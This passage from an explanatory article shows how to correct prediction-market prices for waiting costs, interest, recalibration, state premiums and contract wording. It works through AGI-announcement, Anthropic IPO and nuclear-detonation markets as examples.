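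This explains why so few people sold YES, but not why anyone bought it. According to the post, probably few buyers expected the Second Coming, and they may have hoped to resell when other traders needed cash. In one example, a trader who bought NO at 97 cents later sees a 70-cent contract on New York's mayoral election that seems worth 85 cents. Selling NO at 95 cents loses 2 cents but frees money for the more profitable bet. The person who bought YES at 3 cents can now sell it at 5, even though nobody thinks Jesus has become more likely to return.

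Prices before the 2024 American election fit this account. In late October, Kamala Harris traded at about 0.3 cents in safe Republican states such as Kentucky, and Donald Trump traded at a similar price in safe Democratic states. These prices rose to about 1.5 cents on election day. The post attributes the rise to NO holders selling to raise cash for other election bets. People who had bought at 0.3 cents could then sell for about five times what they had paid, even though the candidates were almost certain to lose in those states.

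Under the resale theory, the discount, and therefore the correction, depends on how badly traders need cash inside the exchange. In June 2024, the Democrats traded at 6.5 cents in Kentucky, though the post puts their true chance at about 1%. Betting against them offered an expected return of about 16% a year, so correcting the price with a rate of 7% would have lowered the estimate only to about 4%. Outside interest rates are also an unreliable guide. Gebele and Matthes found a correlation of only 0.37 between their estimated rates and lending rates on Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, and a weak link with American government bond yields.

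The evidence doesn't show that most YES buyers were planning to resell. One commenter on *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* points out that a YES contract on an impossible event loses value as settlement approaches, so a buyer who plans to resell needs a cash shortage to come soon enough. Others suggest that some people bought YES as a joke, or feared that Polymarket would settle the question incorrectly. Polymarket also pays traders for posting offers, but when the midpoint is below 10 cents they must post on both sides to be paid, which can reward someone for bidding on an event they consider impossible.

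The 2026 version of the market had another source of demand. InGame reports that YES rose from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 cents that February, after Polymarket opened a second market on whether the first market's odds would pass 5%. People could buy YES in the first market to help their bets in the second. A price of a few cents on a near-impossible event can therefore reflect demand from other bets, as well as the event's probability and the interest lost while waiting.

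### Does interest on positions solve the problem?

An exchange can reduce the discount by paying interest while traders wait. Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, though it can change the rate at any time. Only eligible users in the United States with an average monthly balance of at least $250 receive it. Kalshi calculates the interest daily on the account's value, using each contract's last traded price, and pays it monthly.

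Interest makes it reasonable for YES and NO prices to add up to a dollar, because a pair of contracts now earns a return, like a dollar in a savings account. For a trader who wants 4% a year, the interest falls short by only about half a percentage point a year. Over four years, that lowers the ceiling on the price of an impossible event from 14.5 cents to about 2 cents. For a trader who could earn 7% elsewhere, the ceiling falls only from 23.7 cents to 12.5 cents.

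Even half a point a year has a large effect on a 3-cent price. The table assumes that NO buyers set the price and require the full return for a four-year wait.

| Annual return wanted beyond the interest paid | Chance implied by YES at 3 cents |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 0.25 points | 2.0% |
| 0.5 points | 1.0% |
| 0.75 points | below 0.1% |

If YES buyers set the price instead, a gap of half a point implies a chance of about 3.1%. The price is therefore consistent with any belief between 1.0% and 3.1%, which is Page and Clemen's no-trade range after allowing for interest. The lower end deserves more weight if NO buyers require the extra return, since they supply 97 cents of every dollar. If the gap were typically more than about 0.76 points, nobody would buy NO at this price just to hold it to settlement.

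In spring 2026, Polymarket paid 4% a year, but only on positions in 13 political and geopolitical events, including the 2028 American presidential election and whether certain leaders would leave office before 2027. Polymarket funded the payments itself and could change the rate. NO buyers in other long-dated contracts received no such payment, so they bore the full cost of having their money tied up.

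Gebele and Matthes warn that paying interest on only some events might even increase the discount on the others. A trader who holds both YES and NO in an eligible event can collect 4% without betting on the outcome, and may then want a higher return from contracts that pay no interest. Gebele and Matthes have not yet seen clear signs of this in the data.

Some evidence suggests that paying interest on positions reduces the distortion in long-dated prices. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts on Kalshi stayed closer to a dollar than comparable ones on Polymarket and that their prices varied less with the length of the wait. The two exchanges differ in many other ways, so interest may not be the only cause. Gebele and Matthes also cite a simulation by Caleb Maresca (2026), in which interest payments removed about 83% of the distortion.

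Page and Clemen note that Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, yet its long-dated prices were still biased. Traders with smaller balances got no interest, and skilled traders may have had better uses for their money. Someone who earns 2% per trade makes more than 10% from five successive trades by reinvesting the gains, so a bank's interest rate is poor compensation for missing them. Interest also doesn't stop prices from moving when traders suddenly need cash, because they still have to sell their positions to get it.

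### Correcting for the same wait twice

A calibration slope fitted to past prices corrects for every reason those prices differed from outcomes, including the wait. Removing the discount for the wait before applying such a slope therefore corrects for it twice. Gebele and Matthes similarly note that tests of calibration mix misjudgment with the cost of tying up money unless researchers account for the time to settlement.

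Suppose traders correctly judge that an event has a 5% chance, but the wait reduces the value of a future dollar to 97 cents. If NO carries the full discount, it costs 92.15 cents and YES costs 7.85. A slope of 1.20 turns the YES price into the correct 5%. Dividing the NO price by 0.97 gives 95%, which also leaves 5% for the event, but applying the slope after that lowers the estimate to 2.8%.

The error is larger for the four-year contract. Correcting the 3-cent price with Le's average slope of 1.32 gives 1.0%, and so does correcting it for a four-year wait at half a point a year. Applying both corrections gives 0.25%. The two single corrections agree by coincidence, so their agreement isn't evidence that 1.0% is right.

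Avoiding the second correction doesn't make the slope suitable for a four-year wait. Le's trades come mostly from contracts with much shorter waits, so the slope may include too little of the discount for a four-year price. The slope also combines prices from periods with and without interest, because Kalshi began paying interest on both cash and positions in October 2024, initially at 4.05%, more than three years after Le's data start.

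Anyone using both corrections should first remove the discount from past prices, then fit a slope to the adjusted prices and outcomes. A new price needs the same adjustment before that slope is applied. A slope fitted to unadjusted prices is safer to use alone, and only on contracts with a wait and interest payments similar to those of the contracts used to fit it.

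## Does it matter what money is worth if the event happens?

A discount for waiting reduces the value of every dollar paid at settlement by the same proportion. The state premium instead arises because a dollar can be worth more or less to its owner if the event happens than if it doesn't.

### Two bets with the same chance

Suppose you have a 10% chance of losing your job next year and a 10% chance of a large promotion. One contract pays $1,000 if you lose the job, and another pays $1,000 if you get the promotion. Both pay $100 on average. Most people would pay more for the first, because $1,000 matters more in a year without wages than in a year with a higher salary. Anyone who read the two prices as probabilities would wrongly conclude that the job loss was more likely.

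Let m be how useful an extra dollar is to its owner if the event happens, divided by how useful it is if the event doesn't happen. An m of 3 means that a dollar is three times as useful if the event happens. (In this section, m no longer stands for the bookmaker's margin.)

A buyer of YES at price p gains 1 − p dollars if the event happens and loses p dollars if it doesn't. If the true chance is q, the gain and the loss balance when

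q × m × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = m × q / (1 − q)

If we ignore waiting time, the odds implied by the price equal the true odds times m. Dividing the implied odds by m gives the true odds, which can then be converted to a probability. The odds-ratio formula divides by its constant in the same way.

A price of 3 cents gives odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. If m is 0.2, the true odds are 0.155 and the probability is 13.4%. If m is 3, the true odds are 0.0103 and the probability is 1.0%. The same 3-cent price therefore includes a state premium of about −10 cents in the first case and +2 cents in the second.

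Chen and Kay (2026), in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing*, trace this idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who described securities that pay one unit in one state of the world and nothing in any other. A YES contract works the same way. Economists remove the discount for waiting from the price of such a security and call the result a "risk-neutral probability". These numbers add up to 1, as probabilities do, but Chen and Kay stress that they need not match how often the events happen. Dalen (2025), in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets*, uses the same term for Polymarket's prices.

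### Bets on extinction

If humanity dies out, nobody can collect on a winning bet. A dollar is then worth nothing, so m is zero and the formula gives a price of zero, however likely extinction is.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% has no reason to pay even 1 cent for YES, except to resell it. They should be as willing to buy NO as someone who thinks extinction is impossible, because NO pays a dollar in every future in which they are alive to spend it. In practice, YES would stay above zero because buyers of NO would have to wait for their payout, as they did in the market on the return of Jesus. A price of several cents would therefore be weak evidence about the chance of extinction.

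A collapse that leaves survivors is harder to assess. A dollar might be worth three times as much to people who have lost their income, but the exchange might have failed or the currency might be worthless. If winners have a one-in-five chance of collecting usable money, m is 3 × 0.2, or 0.6, and a 3-cent price implies a probability of 4.9%.

Extinction also affects the price of contracts on other subjects. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, show that the price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on futures in which money still has value. Suppose an AI milestone has a 10% chance of happening, and half of the futures in which it happens end in extinction before the contract settles. YES then pays someone in 5% of all futures and NO in 90%, so YES should cost 5/95 of a dollar, or 5.3 cents. That price would be the chance of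 the milestone given that people survive to collect.

People can bet on extinction if the pessimist receives the money first. Suppose a pessimist would normally agree to repay $117 in four years for $100 today, or about 4% annual interest. If they think there is a 10% chance that the world will end before the debt is due, they should be willing to promise $130, or 6.8% a year. A lender who considers extinction impossible gains $13 from the disagreement, provided the pessimist can still repay the debt.

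### Disasters that people survive

If a disaster leaves people poorer but still able to collect, m is above 1. Similarly, homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because the payout arrives when they need it most.

Professionals account for this when they price catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn interest on it, but the bond's issuer keeps some or all of it if a disaster exceeds a set size. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) prices a bond on German windstorms by raising the loss probabilities from its storm simulations with the Wang transform, a method from insurance mathematics. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) describes the transform as adjusting probabilities to reflect people's dislike of risk.

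The transform converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, shifts it by a fixed amount and converts it back. A 1% chance is 2.33 standard deviations below the middle. A shift of 0.4, chosen here for illustration, moves it to 1.93 below, which corresponds to 2.7%, so m in the formula above is about 2.7. The same shift turns a 10% chance into 18.9%, which gives an m of 2.1. A rarer disaster therefore gets a proportionally larger premium.

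A prediction market might not show premiums this large. If a storm threatens one region, traders elsewhere can sell YES to the residents. The storm won't make these sellers poor, so their m is close to 1, and competition among them should push the price down towards the true chance. If a disaster would hurt everyone, there would be no such sellers.

### An AI boom could move m in either direction

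If an event makes people richer, an extra dollar does them less good. Economists often assume that the value of a dollar falls with a person's spending, at a rate set by their caution about risk, γ (gamma). If spending is x times as high when the event happens as when it doesn't, then

m = 1 / x^γ

A γ of 1 gives the logarithmic utility used in the earlier models. With a γ of 2, an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when spending doubles.

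Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define the good outcome of advanced AI as economic growth above 30% a year. After one year of growth at 30% instead of 2%, spending is 27% higher than it would have been, and after four years it is 2.6 times as high. The table gives the probability that a 3-cent price would imply.

| Spending if the event happens | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
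|---|---|---|---|
| 25% lower | 2.3% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% lower, as in a recession | 2.9% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Unchanged | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 27% higher (one year of boom) | 3.8% | 4.8% | 7.5% |
| 2.6 times as high (four years of boom) | 7.5% | 17.7% | 60% |

The range in the bottom row comes entirely from γ, and economists disagree about its value. A contract that pays as soon as a milestone is reached, before most of the growth, belongs nearer the "unchanged" row, although people who expect to be rich may start spending more at once.

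The people who trade might also miss out on the boom. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a leap in AI that raises total output by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household's spending falls by 25%. With Chen's γ of 4, m is 3.2 and the 3-cent price implies a probability of 1.0%, shown in the top right corner of the table. Chen assumed these figures for illustration, and AI agents wrote the paper apart from the preface and most of one appendix. The mechanism is still plausible, because most people own little of the AI companies that would profit.

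For the same event, m can therefore be above 1 for one trader and below 1 for another. Suppose an office worker whose job AI would replace has an m of 3, an AI shareholder has an m of 0.2, and both put the chance of the boom at 3%. The worker would pay up to 8.5 cents for YES as insurance, and the shareholder would sell at any price above 0.6 cents. Both gain from a trade at any price in between, even though they agree about the probability.

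### The argument from interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that expectations about AI should appear in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have no reason to. Lenders would then demand more interest in either case. In the simplest version of the theory,

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + annual chance of extinction

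With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise it to 31%. With growth still at 2%, a 5% annual chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Stock prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while a boom would raise profits.

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked government bonds with later growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and found that higher yields tended to precede faster growth. They found similar results using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries. The changes in growth they studied were ordinary ones, far smaller than a jump to 30%.

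Chow and colleagues first published the argument as a blog post in January 2023, when real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range and far below what an expected boom would produce. Some of the rise may have other causes. Halperin mentions heavy borrowing to build data centres, and a Reuters columnist also points to inflation from higher oil prices.

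This argument provides a check on large corrections for m. Suppose someone claims that the 3-cent contract has a 13.4% chance of paying out, because it concerns an AI boom in which m would be 0.2. If bond investors agreed, a safe dollar paid in four years would be worth about 11% less today, and an interest rate that would otherwise be 4% a year would be 7%. If rates haven't risen that much, the claim can be right only if bond investors have different beliefs or a different m, or if something else is holding rates down.

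Critics have suggested several such forces. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth also brings better products. If a future dollar could buy things that no amount of money buys today, it might be worth more than a dollar now, and people would save to have it then.

The economist Caleb Maresca has reached opposite conclusions about interest rates from different assumptions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. Households compete to accumulate wealth beforehand, and one-year interest rates rise from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. In a later model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.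 Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI in this model shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, so the people who buy safe bonds can end up poorer and more eager to save.

Andrews and Farboodi also studied how bond markets reacted to 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases when forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier. The simple theory predicts that yields would have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign that a boom or extinction was closer.

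Taken literally, the simple model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations. AI profits may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or faster growth may make government debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

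According to Andrews and Farboodi, the June 2026 version of Chow and colleagues' paper includes several exceptions to its argument. Uncertainty about future spending can lower interest rates by making people save more, and a growing variety of products can also lower them. The low interest rates of 2023 were therefore weaker evidence against transformative AI than the original post suggested.

Even if economists settled these disputes, we could not work out m from interest rates alone. A safe bond pays in every future, so its price gives the average value of a later dollar, but the price of a YES contract depends on how that value differs between futures where the event happens and futures where it doesn't.

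### For most contracts, m is close to 1

The state premium depends on how closely the event is linked to the value of money. A football result doesn't change what a dollar is worth to most traders, so m is 1 for them, however cautious they are. Small stakes also keep m close to 1, because a $50 bet hardly changes what the bettor can afford. Traders who spread their money over many unrelated contracts can ignore the risk of any one of them.

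Economic events are more closely linked to what money is worth, but the premium is usually still small. In the table, a recession that cuts spending by 3% lowers the implied probability from 3.0% to 2.7% at the lowest. A single month's inflation figure matters even less. In *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, Angelini (2026) converted Kalshi's inflation contracts into forecasts for 46 monthly releases. The typical error was 0.17 percentage points, half that of a forecast that repeated the previous figure. This result is consistent with an m near 1 but can't establish it, because an m of 1.1 would lower the probability implied by a 30-cent price only to 28%, too small a difference to detect in 46 releases.

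Researchers have begun trying to measure premiums in event contracts directly. Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, proposes a model for separating probability from the risk premium and tests it on 290,730 contracts across six platforms. A sample that large can reveal an average gap between prices and outcomes, but traders who misjudge small chances also create such a gap. Attributing the gap to m therefore requires an assumption about how accurately traders judge those chances.

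Comparing two markets avoids the need to know the true chance, but it can't detect an m that both groups of traders share, because that would raise or lower both sets of prices together. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compares the prices of Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin will pass a given price with probabilities derived from options, which are contracts to buy or sell Bitcoin at a fixed price. Polymarket's prices were higher, especially for unlikely outcomes. The paper suggests that small traders overpay for longshots, or that the two markets adjust for risk differently.

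None of these studies gives a value of m for a four-year AI contract. For most sports, weather and political contracts, setting m to 1 should cause less error than the other distortions do.

### Past outcomes can't reveal m for an event that has never happened

If m had been 3 for thousands of past contracts on local storms, those contracts would have paid out less often than their prices implied. A recalibration curve fitted to them would correct for that gap even if the researcher didn't know what caused it.

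There is no such record for an event that has never happened. The odds implied by the price equal m times the true odds, so a single price isn't enough to work out either one. A price of 3 cents fits a 13.4% chance with an m of 0.2 and a 1.0% chance with an m of 3 equally well. Waiting four years for the contract to settle would add little information, because the event would fail to happen 87% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second.

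Using a correction fitted to other contracts doesn't solve this. A curve fitted to football and elections comes from events where m was close to 1, so applying it to extinction or an AI boom assumes that m is close to 1 there too. A curve fitted to storms would correct in the wrong direction for an event that made traders richer.

Estimating m means looking outside the betting record and judging who trades the contract, how rich or poor the event would leave them, and whether they could collect their winnings. Asking the traders for their own probabilities would help, because the gap between their answers and the price would include m, along with fees and the cost of waiting, which would have to be removed first.

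## Which corrections matter most for AI milestones and catastrophes?

Several markets let people bet on whether an AI company will announce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Markets on catastrophes are rarer, and exchanges sometimes remove them. Both kinds of market can combine a low price, a long wait and an event that might change what money is worth. Their payouts also depend heavily on the wording of the rules, because somebody has to decide whether what happened matches it.

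### What the AI markets were quoting

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows a Kalshi series with successive deadlines. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* covers Polymarket's version of the earliest-deadline question. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026) records a second Kalshi series, which covers any company, not just OpenAI.

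| Question | Exchange and date | Deadline | Price of YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI | Kalshi, spring 2026 | End of 2026 | 15% |
| | | End of 2027 | 26% |
| | | End of 2029 | 44% |
| OpenAI announces AGI | Polymarket, early June 2026 | End of 2026 | 12% |
| Any company announces AGI | Kalshi, 28 March 2026 | 1 April 2028 | 51% |
| | | 1 July 2028 | 48% |
| | | 1 January 2029 | 56% |
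| | | 1 January 2030 | 57% |
| | | 1 January 2031 | 62% |

These quotes are old, and the contracts that expire at the end of 2026 now have less than four weeks left. Polymarket's 12% is a later price than Kalshi's 15%, and the chance of an announcement before a fixed date falls as the date approaches without one. The gap therefore needn't mean that the two exchanges' traders disagreed.

### What an announcement market measures

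Kalshi's OpenAI contract with the latest deadline pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". The rules name OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome and set no test that a system must pass. The contract could therefore pay out for a system that most researchers wouldn't call general, or fail to pay out for one they would call general because OpenAI described it in other words.

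Suppose there is a 25% chance that OpenAI builds something that meets your definition of AGI before the deadline. If it announces AGI in 60% of those cases and never otherwise, the chance of an announcement is 15%. Now suppose the chance of success is only 5%, but OpenAI always announces a success and also announces AGI prematurely in 10% of the cases where it hasn't succeeded. The chance of an announcement is then 14.5%. A price of about 15 cents for a contract on the announcement fits both cases, although AGI is five times as likely in the first. Correcting the price for fees, bias or waiting doesn't show which case is true.

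The any-company series has even looser wording. It pays if any public or private company "officially announces" that it has achieved AGI, so on a literal reading a small start-up's press release would be enough. The price for April 2028 was only 51%, which suggests that traders expected Kalshi to require more. The price therefore partly reflected traders' guesses about how Kalshi would read its own rule.

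Listing specific tests makes a question about general AI less ambiguous. Metaculus has a long-running question on "weakly general" AI that lists the tests a single system must pass. Readers can still disagree about whether passing those tests amounts to general intelligence, but they know which event the forecast refers to.

Employees of an AI company also have an advantage in markets on its announcements. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, reported that bets on one OpenAI model release had reached nearly $10 million and that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. An employee who knows the launch schedule can make the price more accurate in the final weeks, but knows much less about whether the company will claim AGI in 2029. Accurate prices on next week's release are therefore weak evidence that long-dated prices are accurate.

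### Who decides, and what happens when they disagree?

Polymarket settles most questions through UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on disputed outcomes. According to Gebele and Matthes, a proposed outcome becomes final after two hours if nobody objects, and the question can go to a vote if somebody does. ClearMarket reports that only approved users can propose an outcome for the OpenAI contract, and that its rules rely on multiple sources but don't specify which one prevails if they conflict.

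The meaning of one word can decide a very large market. In mid-2025, Polymarket traders argued over whether the jacket and trousers Volodymyr Zelensky wore to a NATO summit were a suit. Several news organisations had called the outfit a suit, but the contract settled at NO after a dispute, so someone who had correctly predicted what he would wear could still have lost the bet.

Bloomberg Law's *Uncertain Bets on Greenland, Venezuela Test Prediction Markets* (2026) describes rule-writing as a growing problem for the exchanges. One of its examples is a Polymarket contract on whether the United States would acquire sovereignty over Greenland by the end of the year. On 7 January the contract was priced at 16%, with more than $2.4 million traded. A permanent lease or a treaty awaiting ratification would be a major event, but a judge might reasonably decide that neither transferred sovereignty.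 "AGI" is vaguer than "sovereignty", which has a long legal history.

Even a small chance of a wrong settlement matters at low prices. Suppose the judge has a 1% chance of settling the contract the wrong way, whether or not the event happens. A 3-cent price implies that the event has about a 2% chance, because almost all mistakes turn a NO into a YES. If the chance of a mistake is 2%, the implied chance of the event falls to about 1%. At 50 cents, the mistakes in each direction cancel out, so the price needs no correction.

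### Turning deadlines into yearly chances

An announcement in 2026 would make all three of Kalshi's OpenAI contracts pay, so the chance for each period is the difference between neighbouring prices.

| First announcement | Calculation | Chance | Chance if none has come earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2026 | 15 | 15% | 15% |
| 2027 | 26 − 15 | 11% | 13% |
| 2028 or 2029 | 44 − 26 | 18% | 24%, or 13% a year |
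| Later or never | 100 − 44 | 56% | – |

The last column divides each chance by the probability that OpenAI has made no announcement by the start of the period. For 2027, that gives 11/85, or 13%. The prices imply the same 13% a year for 2028 and 2029, so traders did not strongly favor any of these years. The annual rate for 2026 was higher, because the 15% covered only part of the year. Traders may have expected an announcement soon, or they may have overpaid for the cheapest contract in the series, as they often do with longshots.

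The cost of waiting distorts the later deadlines most. If buyers of NO want a return half a percentage point a year above the interest Kalshi pays, the 44% falls to about 43% and the 15% hardly changes. If they earn no interest and could get 4% a year elsewhere, the 44% falls to about 35% and the 15% to about 13%, so the later years lose more of their apparent probability than 2026 does.

Two prices in the any-company series can't both be correct probabilities. The contract for an announcement before April 2028 stood at 51%, and the one for before July 2028 stood at 48%, even though any announcement made before April is also made before July. Subtracting the first from the second gives a −3% chance that the first announcement comes in the second quarter of 2028.

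If a trader could buy at those prices, a profit was guaranteed before fees. NO on April would cost 49 cents and YES on July 48 cents, or 97 cents for the pair. The July contract pays a dollar if a company announces AGI before April, the April NO pays a dollar if none does before July, and both pay if the announcement comes between the two dates. The trader would make at least 3 cents before fees, but Kalshi's standard taker fee on the two purchases would be about 3.5 cents, so nobody had a reason to correct the prices. The prices may also have been last trades from different days, in which case the profit never existed.

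A simple repair is to give both dates the average of the two prices, 49.5%. The later differences still look odd:

- The second half of 2028 gets 6.5 percentage points.
- The whole of 2029 gets 1 point.
- 2030 gets 5 points.

The figure for 2029 is probably so low because each price is a cent or two away from where it would be in a busier market. There is no obvious reason why 2029 should be such an unlikely year. If two prices can each be wrong by 2 cents, their difference can be wrong by 4, which is more than the figure for 2029. The series supports a statement such as "about 12 points between mid-2028 and the end of 2030", but it isn't precise enough to show how those points divide between the years.

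### When the listed outcomes really are alternatives

The outcomes in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* are mutually exclusive, because the AI company Anthropic can list its shares only once, at one valuation. Rescaling their prices therefore makes sense, as it does not for overlapping deadlines. The prices below date from early November 2026, when Anthropic was still preparing to list. Each bid is one dollar minus the price of NO.

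| Valuation | Bid for YES | Ask for YES | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $1.25 trillion | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 5.1 | 7.8 | 6.45 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 62.7 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 15.0 | 21.0 | 18.0 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 3.2 | 11.1 | 7.15 |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Above $2.50 trillion | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Total (cents) | 87.1 | 111.5 | 99.3 |

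The midpoints add up to 99.3 cents, and the remaining 0.7 cents leaves room for the possibility that Anthropic wouldn't list by the end of 2027, so they need no further rescaling. Rescaling the asks instead would give the leading range 61% and the $2.00–2.25 trillion range 10%, compared with 65.5% and 7% from the midpoints.

The AGI markets may have similarly wide spreads. The ask on the $2.00–2.25 trillion range was more than three times the bid, even though traders had exchanged about $52,000 of contracts on it. Polymarket's OpenAI contract had a total volume of only $78,000 in June.

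### One contract, step by step

That OpenAI contract makes a reasonable worked example, since it has a low price, an ambiguous event and a wait of 211 days.

The first correction concerns the contract's wording, which covers an announcement by OpenAI before 2027, as judged through UMA. Every figure below is an estimate of the chance of that outcome. Anyone who wants the chance of AGI itself has to also estimate how often the two would coincide.

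ClearMarket lists a price of 12% but no bid or ask. The Anthropic contracts with the most similar volumes had spreads of about 6 to 8 cents, so a bid of 9 cents and an ask of 15 would be plausible here. The midpoint is still the best single figure, and it needs no rescaling.

The third step is to bound the effect of waiting. Polymarket's holding rewards in spring 2026 covered political and geopolitical events, so this contract earned no interest. If buyers could get 4% a year elsewhere, the chance is 10.0% if buyers of NO set the price and 12.3% if buyers of YES set it.

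Recalibration is an alternative to that step, because calibration slopes already include the cost of waiting. Le's Polymarket slopes for trades more than a month before closing range from 1.07 to 1.34, which lowers 12% to between 10.6% and 6.5%. A 12-cent price falls within the range Le used, but none of these slopes comes from technology contracts.

The discounting estimate is preferable here because it relies on a rate of return that the reader can check. The lower slopes give nearly the same answer, but this is weak support because nobody knows which slope applies to this kind of question.

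The state premium should be small. An announcement in the last months of 2026 would hardly change what most traders could afford by the time the contract settled, although it would move share prices at once. Even if a dollar were worth only 0.8 times as much after an announcement, the estimate would rise from 10% to 12%.

A fair estimate is about 10%, with a range from 4% to 15%. The low end comes from applying the steepest slope to a price of 9 cents, and the high end from taking a price of 15 cents at face value. The range is wide because the market was thin and the right correction is uncertain. It does not account for a possible mistake by the judge.

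### The same steps at 3 cents and at 50 cents

The table compares the four-year contract, which has a bid of 2 cents and an ask of 4, to a 50-cent contract that has the same 2-cent spread and settles in three months. Each row starts again from the market price, so the rows should not be added together.

| Step | 3 cents, four years | 50 cents, three months |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of margin formula | 2.3% to 3.9% | 50% |
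| Waiting: half a point a year above the interest paid | 1.0% to 3.1% | 49.9% to 50.1% |
| Waiting: 4% a year and no interest | 0% to 3.5% | 49.5% to 50.5% |
| Recalibration, with slopes from 1.08 to 1.73 | 0.24% to 2.3% | 50% |
| 1% chance of a wrong settlement | 2.0% | 50% |
| State premium, with m from 3 to 0.2 | 1.0% to 13.4% | 25% to 83% |

For the 50-cent contract, a reader can ignore every correction in the table except the state premium. Even the state premium will rarely apply in full, because three months is too short for most events to make people much richer or poorer.

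For the 3-cent contract, the choice of margin formula matters least of the steps that require judgment, changing the estimated probability by a factor of 1.7. Recalibration can cut the estimate by 90%, and the assumption about waiting can reduce it to zero. When time is limited, it is therefore better to check whether the exchange pays interest on the position before comparing the power formula with Shin's.

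The state premium is the only step in the table that can raise a 3-cent price substantially. Setting m to 1 is safe enough for a contract on a model release or a benchmark score, but m may be the largest correction for a contract on an AI-driven boom, and it can move the estimate in the opposite direction from the correction for the cost of waiting.

### A market on nuclear detonations

404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed a market titled "Nuclear weapon detonation by …?" after close to a million dollars of trading. Polymarket archived the page, which is unusual because many of its old markets remain visible after they have paid out. The market therefore has no live price to correct, but the wording of such contracts is still instructive.

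The data site Struct publishes the rules of a Polymarket contract on whether a nuclear detonation will occur between 17 December 2025 and the end of 2026. The contract covers any detonation on Earth or in space, including tests and accidents, but excludes dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material. Struct lists 365 traders and $139,000 of trading.

Readers who saw a price for this contract would probably have taken it as the chance of nuclear war. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market closer to that question, *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*. In May 2026 its 53 traders put the chance at 2%. The rules exclude tests, accidents and retaliation for an earlier nuclear attack. The last exclusion hardly matters, because the earlier attack would already have settled the market at YES.

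The forecasting group Sentinel, which scans the news for signs of global catastrophe, estimated around November 2025 that the United States had a 2.2% chance of carrying out a "critically" explosive nuclear test before 2027. If that chance is independent of Manifold's 2%, the chance of at least one of the two events is about 4.2%, not counting tests by other countries. On these figures, events that involve no attack would have accounted for more than half of a fair price for the Polymarket contract.

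A critical test produces a nuclear chain reaction, but the explosion can be very small. Whether it would count as a "successful nuclear detonation" under Polymarket's rules might depend on which experts the judges believed and whether the government that ran the test admitted it.

A contract like this needs a large state premium for only some of the events it covers. A test in a desert would not change the value of money, but a nuclear exchange might leave traders unable to collect. The price would therefore reflect the chance of a test fairly well but could badly understate the chance of a war. No single value of m can correct the price, because the events have very different consequences.

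### Forecasts that tie up no money

Forecasters who state a probability without betting lose no interest while they wait, pay no fees, and don't have to worry about collecting a payout after a catastrophe. Their forecasts therefore avoid three of the distortions in market prices, which makes them a useful comparison for the questions where those distortions are largest.

They can also express smaller chances. Sentinel (2024) put the chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon on Ukrainian soil at 0.46%. An exchange with whole-cent prices could not show that figure, but Polymarket's Anthropic market, with quotes in tenths of a cent, could have come close.

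Unpaid forecasts also depend on a choice of formula, because someone has to combine several people's answers. Sentinel's forecasters put the chance of an American nuclear test at between 1% and 5%. The ordinary midpoint is 3%. The geometric midpoint, the square root of the two figures' product, is 2.2%, which matches the group's published estimate. The choice of average can therefore lower a group's forecast for an unlikely event by about a quarter, and a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which average was used.

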